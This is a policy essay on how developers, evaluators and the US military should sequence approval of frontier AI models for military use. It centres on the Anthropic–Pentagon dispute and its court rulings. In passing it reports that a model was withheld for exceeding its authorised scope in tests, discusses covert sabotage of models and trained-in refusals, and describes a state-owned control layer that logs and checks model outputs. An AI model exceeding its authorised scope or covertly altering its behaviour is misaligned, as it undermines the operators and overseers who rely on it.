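A leading model may be surpassed within 90 days. OpenAI received clearance for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on July 8, 2026, and in September British testers published results for the more capable GPT-6 Astra. If the reviews of GPT-5.6 had started on July 8, a 120-day series would have ended on November 5 and the 90-day version on October 6. Either way, the force would have approved a model that its own supplier had already surpassed. Michael told reporters that "every month this industry changes", and perhaps every week. He was arguing for using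 several suppliers and gave no measurements, but the July and September dates broadly support him.

This is a good argument for overlapping the reviews, but a weaker one for skipping any. A model does not get worse when a competitor overtakes it, and for target proposals a tested older version may still be the safer choice. If the developer and the evaluator finish before the public launch, the remaining delay is only the military's 60 days, though that is still twice the 30 days in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy.

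### Drugs for American troops

Armed forces have had to share decisions with civilian reviewers before. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve medicines for American troops as well as for the public. Kelly (2023), who has worked as a lawyer for both the FDA and the Army's medical research command, gives the history in *Enhanced Engagement*.

The services' surgeons general long made these decisions themselves. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required proof that new drugs work and gave the FDA more control over experiments with unapproved ones. Under agreements of 1964 and 1974, the Department could still approve its own classified drug studies if it reported relevant findings to the FDA. A 1987 agreement ended the Department's exemptions, and in return the FDA promised to review urgent defence needs quickly and to assign staff with security clearances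 to classified applications. None of the agreements covered what to do with unapproved drugs if an enemy seemed about to use chemical or biological weapons.

That situation arose in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Department wanted to give troops an experimental vaccine against botulinum toxin and pyridostigmine bromide, a pill that helps the body withstand nerve gas if taken beforehand. The FDA had long approved the pill for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, at daily doses up to six times those planned for troops. It had not approved the pill for use against nerve gas, so the Department needed separate permission. It is therefore well established in medicine that approval covers a use as well as a product.

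On October 30 the Department asked for a rule that would let it give such drugs without each soldier's informed consent. The FDA issued the rule on December 21 and granted waivers for both products on January 8, 1991, 70 days after the request and nine days before the fighting began. The FDA attached conditions, including a time limit and a requirement that no satisfactory alternative exist.

The civilian reviewer kept its place in the order and answered in time, but its late approval caused problems. Soldiers took the pills themselves without consistent records, medical staff did not enter the vaccine on vaccination cards, and the troops received too little information about either product. Kelly attributes much of this to the short interval between the waivers and the war. A commander permitted to use a new model only a week before an operation would have similar trouble training operators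 and setting up logs.

The question of who should decide came up again in 2017. Special operations troops were using French freeze-dried plasma under a research protocol, and the Department of Defense worried that ordinary units would not have it in a war with North Korea. Congress responded with a clause in the annual defence act that let the defence secretary authorise such products in an emergency (Kelly, 2018, *Public Law 115-92*). The FDA and other interested parties objected. On December 12, hours after the clause became law, a second act repealed it.

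Under the compromise in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 115-92* (2017), the defense secretary determines whether there is a military emergency or a significant potential for one. The health secretary then has 45 days to decide whether to make the declaration that allows emergency authorisations. The FDA still decides on each product, but it must speed up its reviews when the defense secretary asks, and meet the Defense Department twice a year to go through the military's products. It authorised the plasma on July 10, 2018, almost seven months after the law passed. The FDA says the wider programme provides continuing technical advice to help the Department develop products faster.

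The plasma case shows that a civilian reviewer can go first while the military still takes part in the process. The military can declare the emergency and set the priorities, while the reviewer studies likely products before anyone needs them. CAISI, the American AI testing centre, could work with the Department in the same way, though unlike the FDA it can only advise.

The products also differ. A drug's composition stays the same after approval, while a developer may replace a model several times a year. A reviewer from outside the force is also more valuable for a targeting model, because a bad model mostly harms people outside the force. A bad drug mostly harms the troops who take it, and their commanders have strong reasons to care about them.

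### Military aircraft

American forces certify their own aircraft. The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) requires every aircraft they own, lease or operate to be assessed for safe flight and approved before it flies. In each military department, a general, an admiral or a civilian official of equivalent rank issues the approval. The Department of the Air Force also requires approval before an aircraft's first flight with the service.

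This system requires the organisation that manages the process to be independent enough of the purchasing programme and operational pressure to make an objective assessment. Supporters of leaving AI decisions to the military could cite the system, but Michael's double role, removing barriers and approving autonomous weapons, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The military can also use civilian evidence when it approves aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft, and its *Type Certification Procedures For Military Commercial Derivative Aircraft* (2015) covers military aircraft derived from commercial ones, such as a tanker based on an airliner. A service may base its own approval on an FAA certificate if it first addresses any differences in configuration, flight profile, intended use and operating environment.

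This pattern is useful for frontier models, which are also commercial products that armed forces adapt. The Department could accept the developer's and the evaluator's results as a starting point and concentrate on what has changed, such as weaker safeguards, new tools, classified data and an enemy who tries to deceive the model. It would not have to repeat every test, but a model's commercial success would not prove that the model is fit for an operation.

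The airworthiness policy also provides for emergencies. If there is no time for a full assessment, the airworthiness authorities must give commanders a way to fly the mission with practical measures to reduce the risk. The authorities set out this procedure in advance in their own guidance.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on the quality of the tests. Aircraft certifiers can work from an established military handbook of design criteria, but no comparable handbook exists for models that propose targets. Pozniak and Sania screened nearly 80,000 research papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that directly concern evaluating AI for foreign policy, which they take to include the use of force. Such a search would miss classified studies, but a military AI authority would still have much less public research to rely on than its aviation counterpart, so it would need the developer's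 findings more.

### The case for putting the developer first

The developer's knowledge is most useful before others have spent money on the model. Anthropic, for example, warned that its models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Hearing such a warning early saves the evaluator and the commander a great deal of work if it is right, and they can still test the claim and look for another supplier in case it is wrong.

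Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, starts from the freedom to contract. The military decides what to buy, companies decide what to sell and on what conditions, and neither is wrong to walk away. He mentions robot makers that have pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose machines. On this view, a developer may refuse at the start, as any seller may.

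This symmetry is less convincing when the military has a single supplier. While Claude was the only frontier model on classified systems, Anthropic's refusal could have left the Department without a replacement for months. But the Department had created that dependence itself, and by May 2026 it had agreements with eight other companies. One company's refusal has less effect on national policy when its competitors are willing to sell.

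A stronger objection is that a company may refuse for moral reasons that its tests cannot support, as Anthropic did when it called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Another company could refuse something the public wants. Reviewing first only allows a company to act on its moral judgment before anyone depends on its product, and does not make that judgment more reliable.

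A developer's refusal to allow a military use of its AI currently provides some of the check that independent reviewers provide for drugs and aircraft. The rules in those fields give manufacturers no veto over military use, which seems to weigh against giving AI developers one. But medicine has a regulator that can refuse approval, and aviation has independent certifiers with settled criteria. The case for a developer veto would be weaker if the state had an AI evaluator with similar powers.

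### The case for putting the state first

Those who want the state's review to come first stress accountability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative advocacy group that filed a brief supporting the government. He argues that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, and that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael has made the same point about companies that impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

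Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Department also feared deaths if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, and that the appeals court found this fear reasonable even though Anthropic meant no harm. Losing a tool in the middle of a mission could endanger soldiers whatever the developer's motives.

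Both arguments are strongest against a late veto. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and a company that declines at the start cannot strand a unit in the field. So he and a supporter of developer-first review could agree that a developer should settle its objections before integration. They would still disagree about usage policies like Anthropic's, which restrict the customer after delivery. A developer can reduce that problem by stating its limits precisely and asking the buyer to confirm that it can work within them while it can still choose another supplier.

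The military does have one good reason to be involved from the beginning. Only it can tell the other reviewers whether they are testing a model for travel forms or for air strikes. But it can describe the intended use at the start and still make its decision after the other reviews. That order leaves the final choice with the state, as Thayer wants, and gives the commander more information for making it.

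Accountability is a weaker reason for giving the military sole control over the limits. No statute bans autonomous weapons, so under sole control they would be governed largely by the Department's own policy. Castro wants Congress to set the rules instead of either side. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to add limits to the defence authorisation act for 2027. A statute would settle whether the most disputed uses were allowed before any review began. All suppliers would face the same limits, and neither a company nor a defence secretary could bargain them away in a contract.

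## When the developer refuses: Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Anthropic and the Department disagreed over the terms of use for Claude, a model the military already relied on. US intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, and Anthropic's policy for defence work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Department told the company to drop both limits. Within a year the dispute had led to a presidential ban, two official findings that Anthropic was a security risk, and two court rulings that seem to contradict each other.

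### The talks

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in its August 2026 order, mostly from undisputed facts. The talks began over a plan to put Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department wanted a contract that let the military, its contractors and their subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December 4, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months.

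Amodei defended the two limits largely by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for either use. But Anthropic also argued that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so better test results might not have changed its position. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

Michael objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful operations. He said Anthropic's leaders told a December 4 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the policy otherwise allowed no exceptions, but Michael took it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". A phone call might suit a planner with a week to prepare, but not an officer with minutes to respond to an attack. Judge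 Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

Michael also held against Anthropic an executive's comment to a software vendor questioning Claude's use in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the model's performance, the legality of the operation or something else. Before the break, Amodei told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

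Meanwhile, both sides made their case in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had just ordered that all the Department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording, said the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### Ultimatum and ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

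The threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the military could not do without Anthropic, while the other threat treated the company as a danger to military systems. These positions conflict, though slightly less than they appear to, because a military that depends on a tool has more to lose if the tool fails. But it makes little sense to compel a company to supply a model if the Department fears the company will sabotage it. The Act would have addressed a different concern, that Anthropic would withhold Claude from uses the Department wanted.

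In a public statement on February 26, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Department's terms. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Some agencies cut off access to Claude the same day.

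Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording: "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts heard the case

Hegseth relied on two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from certain national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. He must first determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

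The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to executive agencies generally. Its definition covers the risk that a person, rather than an adversary, "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer quotes it. A supplier excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in the D.C. Circuit and one in the California district court.

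The courts' first orders differed. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the presidential ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

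MeriTalk reported that, in practice, Anthropic could not get Department contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude in anything except their work for the Department. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the April order a "resounding victory for military readiness".

### The two rulings

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
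|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Government actions under review | The presidential ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation | The Section 4713 designation |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Evidence of a risk | No articulable basis to expect sabotage | "Ample support" for a national security risk |
| Role of Anthropic's public criticism | A substantial motive for the government's actions | No causal connection with the exclusion |
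| Notice to Anthropic | It should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Urgency justified acting first, and Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Outcome | Anthropic wins on nearly every claim | The exclusion stands |

Lin ruled without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. On retaliation, she relied heavily on the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public.

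The government replied that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years while the government praised its work and granted it security clearances. Second, the government now feared that Anthropic might, whatever the contract said, secretly alter a model to fit its moral views, so signing would not have spared the company. The second reason is less convincing, because a customer has less cause to suspect a supplier that accepts its terms.

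Lin's finding on process rests on a factual mistake by the Department. Michael's memorandum focused on the possibility that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. In a declaration of March 17 he still called this "reasonably likely", but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates. Lin concluded that Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding quickly if the Department had asked.

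She also found that the designation broke the rules for using Section 3252. That law is aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its objections openly. The Department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, yet his six identical notices to Congress discussed no alternatives. The government conceded that Hegseth's order for contractors to stop all business with Anthropic had no statutory basis.

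Lin ruled against Anthropic on one point, holding that it had not shown that the president exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Department free to end its relationship with the company lawfully and choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit considered a narrower question and was more deferential. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported in May that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth's judgment. Katsas wrote the court's opinion in September. According to Steptoe, the majority required only that Hegseth's determination be reasonable and held that courts should resolve ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

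The majority then held that a risk under Section 4713 need not involve malice. It was enough that Claude could fail when the Department needed it, whatever Anthropic intended. On this reading, the Department may avoid a supplier whose limits could leave it without a function, even if the supplier is honest about those limits.

The majority relied on limited evidence for this conclusion. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and there was evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. The refusals Lin discussed involved the commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not Claude Gov. But the test was deferential, so the court only had to decide whether a reasonable official could worry about a refusal in wartime.

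Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, adds that the majority counted Anthropic's doubts about the Department's "AI-first" strategy as evidence of risk. The majority's reasoning here is harder to defend, because a supplier may disagree with a customer's strategy and still deliver a dependable product.

### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she argued that the 2018 act requires the same malicious intent as Section 3252, and that Hegseth therefore had no authority to use it against Anthropic.

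Much depends on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". The phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage, and a general term in that position often takes its meaning from the specific ones before it. Read this way, manipulating a product means tampering with it for hostile purposes. The wording also offers support for the majority's reading, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, the introduction of unwanted functions, and could have applied it to every item if it had wanted to require malice throughout.

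Both readings are plausible, but the majority's reading covers far more suppliers. Almost any software company can change its product in an update, and many have terms that a customer may dislike. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the majority's reading would cover a logistics firm that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government that hasn't paid its bills. Henderson's reading would leave such disputes to contract law and ordinary purchasing decisions.

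### How both rulings can stand

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. Steptoe report that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that Section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. It held only that a different, differently worded law does not require one. The government needed only one valid designation to exclude Claude from Department contracts, and it now has one. Lin's ruling still matters for the wider measures, because other agencies may buy from Anthropic and military contractors may deal with it in their other business.

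The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Hegseth's actions punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to a failed negotiation. Part of the difference is that Lin reviewed more actions than the D.C. Circuit did, including an order to contractors that went far beyond any security need. But she also held that the formal designation was retaliatory.

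The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's account is the ultimatum of February 24, in which Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term but did not ask it to stop criticising the Department. Michael, the official who assessed the risk, provided the strongest evidence against that account when his memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The failed negotiation was clearly a cause of the exclusion, but given the memorandum, "no causal connection" with the company's speech seems too strong.

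Both judgments can remain in force because neither court has authority over the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, and only the Supreme Court could settle a conflict between the Ninth and D.C. Circuits.

### What neither court decided

Neither court decided whether the two restrictions were wise. Lin treated Anthropic's warnings about reliability as speech on a matter of public concern, which the Constitution protects whether or not the warnings are correct. The D.C. Circuit held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Nobody presented evidence at a trial about how often Claude would choose the wrong target or how many uninvolved Americans a surveillance system built on it would monitor.

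Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the Department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He added that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

If that was so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Department little in obvious cases and more in borderline ones. A system that shoots down incoming drones without waiting for approval might count as lethal autonomous warfare if one of the incoming aircraft has a crew. An analyst who searches purchased location data for a foreign agent's contacts may collect records on thousands of Americans. A spokesman's statement about present intentions would not have settled such cases for either side. Government lawyers would have decided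 whether the use was permissible under the Department's clause, while Anthropic's policy would have given the company a say as well.

### The Department's case

The Department's case centred on the fear that a tool failing halfway through an operation could get people killed. Michael's first version, that Anthropic might switch Claude off from outside, did not survive the litigation, but a more modest version did. Training shapes what a model refuses, and nobody can list in advance every request it will refuse. Anthropic had also told the Department that it objected on principle to certain uses. A supplier with such objections has a motive to train them into the next version of its model. The Department's tests might miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances, when a commander may have no time to find a replacement.

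Lin answered that many suppliers of defence software could secretly make an unwanted change, and that the Department had not shown its tests would fail to catch one. The Department also controls when it installs a new version. One could add that a company planning sabotage would probably sign the contract and keep its objections to itself. These are good replies to the charge that Anthropic was a potential saboteur, but they give the Department no reason to keep buying a product whose limits it finds unworkable.

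Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, makes the Department's case without relying on the sabotage argument. He agrees with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, but he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool. Officers have to plan around what a model will do. A phrase such as "mass surveillance" is open to interpretation, and the company's interpretation could change with its management.

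The Department had another reason to formally exclude Anthropic rather than just stop buying from it. It got Claude partly through other companies' products, so ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed the model. Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this concern in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules offer ways to deal with subcontractors. The concern is still a more practical justification for a formal exclusion than the theory that Anthropic might poison its models.

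### Anthropic's case

Anthropic refused only two uses, and it did so on professional grounds. The company knew more than the Department about how Claude fails. It explained why the model was unsuitable for certain work and offered to help the Department move to another provider. Engineers in other fields are supposed to do the same, for example by refusing to certify a bridge for heavier traffic than it was designed to carry.

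This argument is weaker for surveillance than for weapons, because the objection to surveillance was partly moral. But Anthropic claimed in court only that the government could not punish it for declining a sale and for explaining why.

The penalties went well beyond the loss of a customer. Before Lin's first injunction, more than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner switched to a competitor's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts the government's approach with winding down the relationship, as a dissatisfied customer usually would.

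Seventeen former national security officials raised a broader objection in a brief of October 20, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. The officials argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Department dislikes can lead to a designation. They also warn that the government could lose access to advanced models while it competes with China.

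The evidence for this warning is mixed so far. OpenAI negotiated its own limits and the Department did not designate it, so officials evidently tolerate some safeguards, at least when the contract ties them to existing law. But the Department's case against Anthropic included one executive's question about one operation, although the company took no action and later confirmed that it had no objection. Other suppliers may be deterred in a less visible way and ask fewer questions about how the military uses their models. The Department would then hear less about failures from the people best placed to recognise them.

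### Terms after integration, reasons after the announcement

The Department had several chances to settle the terms of use before it depended on Claude. The restrictions were in force when it cleared the model for sensitive unclassified work, and again when it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic in July 2025. It did not demand that the company remove them until the autumn. If it had raised the issue before signing, either side could have declined the agreement much more easily.

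In February, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a danger to national security and, in the same post, required it to keep serving the Department for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction to the D.C. Circuit. The transition period made practical sense, because removing a working tool overnight would have caused the disruption that the Department said it feared. But it weakened the argument that the threat was too urgent for the Department to hear from the company first.

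The D.C. Circuit accepted the claim of urgency, partly because the Iran war began within days of the dispute. It also pointed out that Anthropic eventually got to respond, and that its answers did not change Hegseth's findings. But by then Hegseth had told the public that his decision was final, and his lawyers were defending it in two courts, so a response had less chance of changing anything.

The former officials make a similar point about February 27, writing that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext". Hegseth's announcement came four days before the formal determination. Lin compared this with an immigration case in which the Supreme Court accepted that an agency had genuinely reconsidered a policy over six weeks. Michael, by contrast, produced his assessment one business day after Hegseth's post.

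A proper sequence might have led to the same exclusion. If the Department had sent Anthropic a draft of Michael's memorandum in early February, the company could have explained that it has no access to deployed models, and an official outside the negotiation could have assessed the remaining concerns. That official might still have decided that trained-in refusals and uncertain terms made Claude unsuitable for combat. But the Department would have had a sounder reason for its decision, and probably would not have needed to extend it to contractors' unrelated business.

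### The litigation since September

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling.

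Leon Panetta, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, and a group of Catholic theologians joined the former officials in supporting the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

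Courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing by the full court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think this one has better odds than most because of the dissent, the conflict with the California court and the novelty of the issues. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels on executive power.

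In April the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in the California case to the Ninth Circuit. The two sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it now has. The August judgment can also be appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which would have to consider for itself whether the government retaliated against Anthropic.

The Department ordered Claude's removal before either court had ruled. On March 5, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, a period that ended at the start of September. The position of contractors is less clear. Steptoe noted in October that the Department had told some of them to remove Anthropic's products but had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database,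 which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The Department had also suggested that the ban covers some systems that contractors do not use for government work, which may exceed its authority.

The two sides have come close to a deal before, according to Michael's email of March 4. In April Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, and Anthropic called the talks productive. The district court's order cites news reports from around that time that the NSA had begun deploying the model. The government's interest in Anthropic's newest model gives both sides a reason to settle, but they were still in court in mid-November.

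If Anthropic won on rehearing, it would regain the right to compete for the Department's contracts, and its partners could again offer Claude in their military products, though the Department has since signed up Anthropic's competitors. A win would not put Claude back on classified networks, because the Department could still refuse to buy it, as Lin's order expressly allows.

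## Fallback rules for refusals, delays and changed models

A fallback rule sets out in advance who decides when a reviewer refuses, disagrees or misses a deadline, how long they have, and whether the military may keep using the model in the meantime. When the talks over Claude stalled in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose the next step himself, giving Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" or face a ban.

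The Department already has such rules for counter-drone weapons. Under Hegseth's memorandum of September 28, 2026, every obstacle to approval has an owner, a deadline and a route to a higher official, according to ExecutiveGov. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials issue interim or time-limited approvals. If they do not answer within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The corrected copy of the memorandum that Vincent reported in November may differ in some details. Officials could adapt most of these rules to language models.

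### The developer refuses a use

A developer can supply a model for intelligence summaries and still object when a commander wants it to rank targets. If the contract makes the objection binding, the developer could stretch a vague term such as "mass surveillance" to cover a use it merely dislikes, or use the threat of refusal to get a better price. If the contract instead allows any lawful use, military officials can dismiss a sound technical warning as interference.

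NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, favours the military. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, it directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* also describes termination as a requirement, but MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* describes it as an option. Either way, a company that objects to several uses puts its other defence contracts at risk, so it may withhold later warnings.

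A compromise would be to suspend only the disputed use, for a fixed number of days, while the agreed uses continue. The developer would put its objection in writing and state whether it concerns the model's performance or a matter of principle. An evaluator can test a claim about performance, but the contract should decide matters of principle because no test can settle them. If both sides listed the use as prohibited before they signed, the refusal stands. Otherwise, the developer may decline to help with the new use but may not withdraw the version it has already delivered.

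Somebody has to decide whether a disputed use falls within the list. A named official can do this quickly, but an official who is also responsible for getting AI into service will tend to side with the command. An independent panel of engineers and lawyers with security clearances would be more credible to the company but slower, and whoever picks the members can influence the result. Both sides should therefore agree on the members when they sign the contract, and give the panel a deadline.

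Narrowing the use often makes a ruling unnecessary. A developer that objects to a model choosing people as targets may accept one that finds missile launchers in open country. Users may gradually widen the task once they have the tool. It is safer to enforce the narrow use with software around the model than with a written instruction, and to let the approval expire unless somebody renews it.

### The developer withholds the model

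Developers sometimes withhold a model from everyone, but a model that is too dangerous for the public may still be available to the state. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Anthropic restricted Mythos more selectively, beginning in April with a programme for defensive cybersecurity work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that by August the government was discussing collaboration on the model in "an array of sensitive contexts".

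A force that never had GPT-6.1 Astra can carry on with GPT-6 Astra, so the simplest rule is to accept the developer's decision to withhold the newer model. That rule favours the developer, which could cite safety when it really wants better terms. The military can guard against this by asking for the test results behind the decision. If OpenAI's tests showed that the newer model exceeds its instructions, a commander would want to know anyway, since the older version may have a milder form of the same fault.

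Withdrawing a model that units already use is more serious. A contract could require the developer to keep supporting the delivered version for a notice period, perhaps the 180 days that the Department gave itself to remove Claude. The military could use the model during that time for the purpose that made the developer leave, so the old limits should continue to apply until the notice period ends.

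The longer-term answer is to make suppliers easier to replace. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors, MeriTalk reports. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design for the systems that would use those models. They argue that a supplier can shape military decisions without giving orders, by building in refusals, changing the model in an update, threatening to withdraw it, or leaving the user unable to find out why the model refused a request. Staff may also adapt their habits to what one supplier's model does well.

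Wei and Shu propose putting the model behind software that the state owns. Data enters with a record of its source, and one or more models turn it into a summary or a list of options in a common format. The state's software chooses which model to use, checks the output against the state's own rules and sends it to a person for approval. It logs the version, the prompts and the human decisions, so that staff can investigate a failure or return to an earlier version. If a supplier leaves, staff switch to another model or work in a reduced mode prepared in advance. They would ask of every purchase whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

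The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its design would make it easier to connect a new model, but the new model may fail in different cases from the old one, and the common format would hide the difference. A model is a real replacement only if it has already passed trials for the same use. For target proposals, a force would have to pay for trials of both models before it knew whether it would need the second.

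The design also gives the state control over every limit, including which requests the system refuses. This protects commanders if a supplier changes its mind, but it also removes an outside check, so the reviews by the evaluator and the military authority matter more.

### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The harshest response to a refusal is to compel the developer. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, but Lawfare noted at the time that the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain risk designation.

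The Act's reach depends on what the government asks for. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the power to put government orders ahead of other customers' from the power to make a company accept contracts and to allocate its services. Agencies regularly use the priority power, including for software. With a frontier model, it would give the military the same product as everyone else, but sooner. Presidents have used the allocation power far less. They used it to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, and its limits remain largely untested.

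If the government demanded Claude without the usage policy, it could argue that the weights stay the same and only the terms of sale change. The Act lets the president allocate services on the conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the policy's limits are part of the product and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. Regulations under the Act let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied", or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side's case is certain, but that the breadth of the allocation power favours the government.

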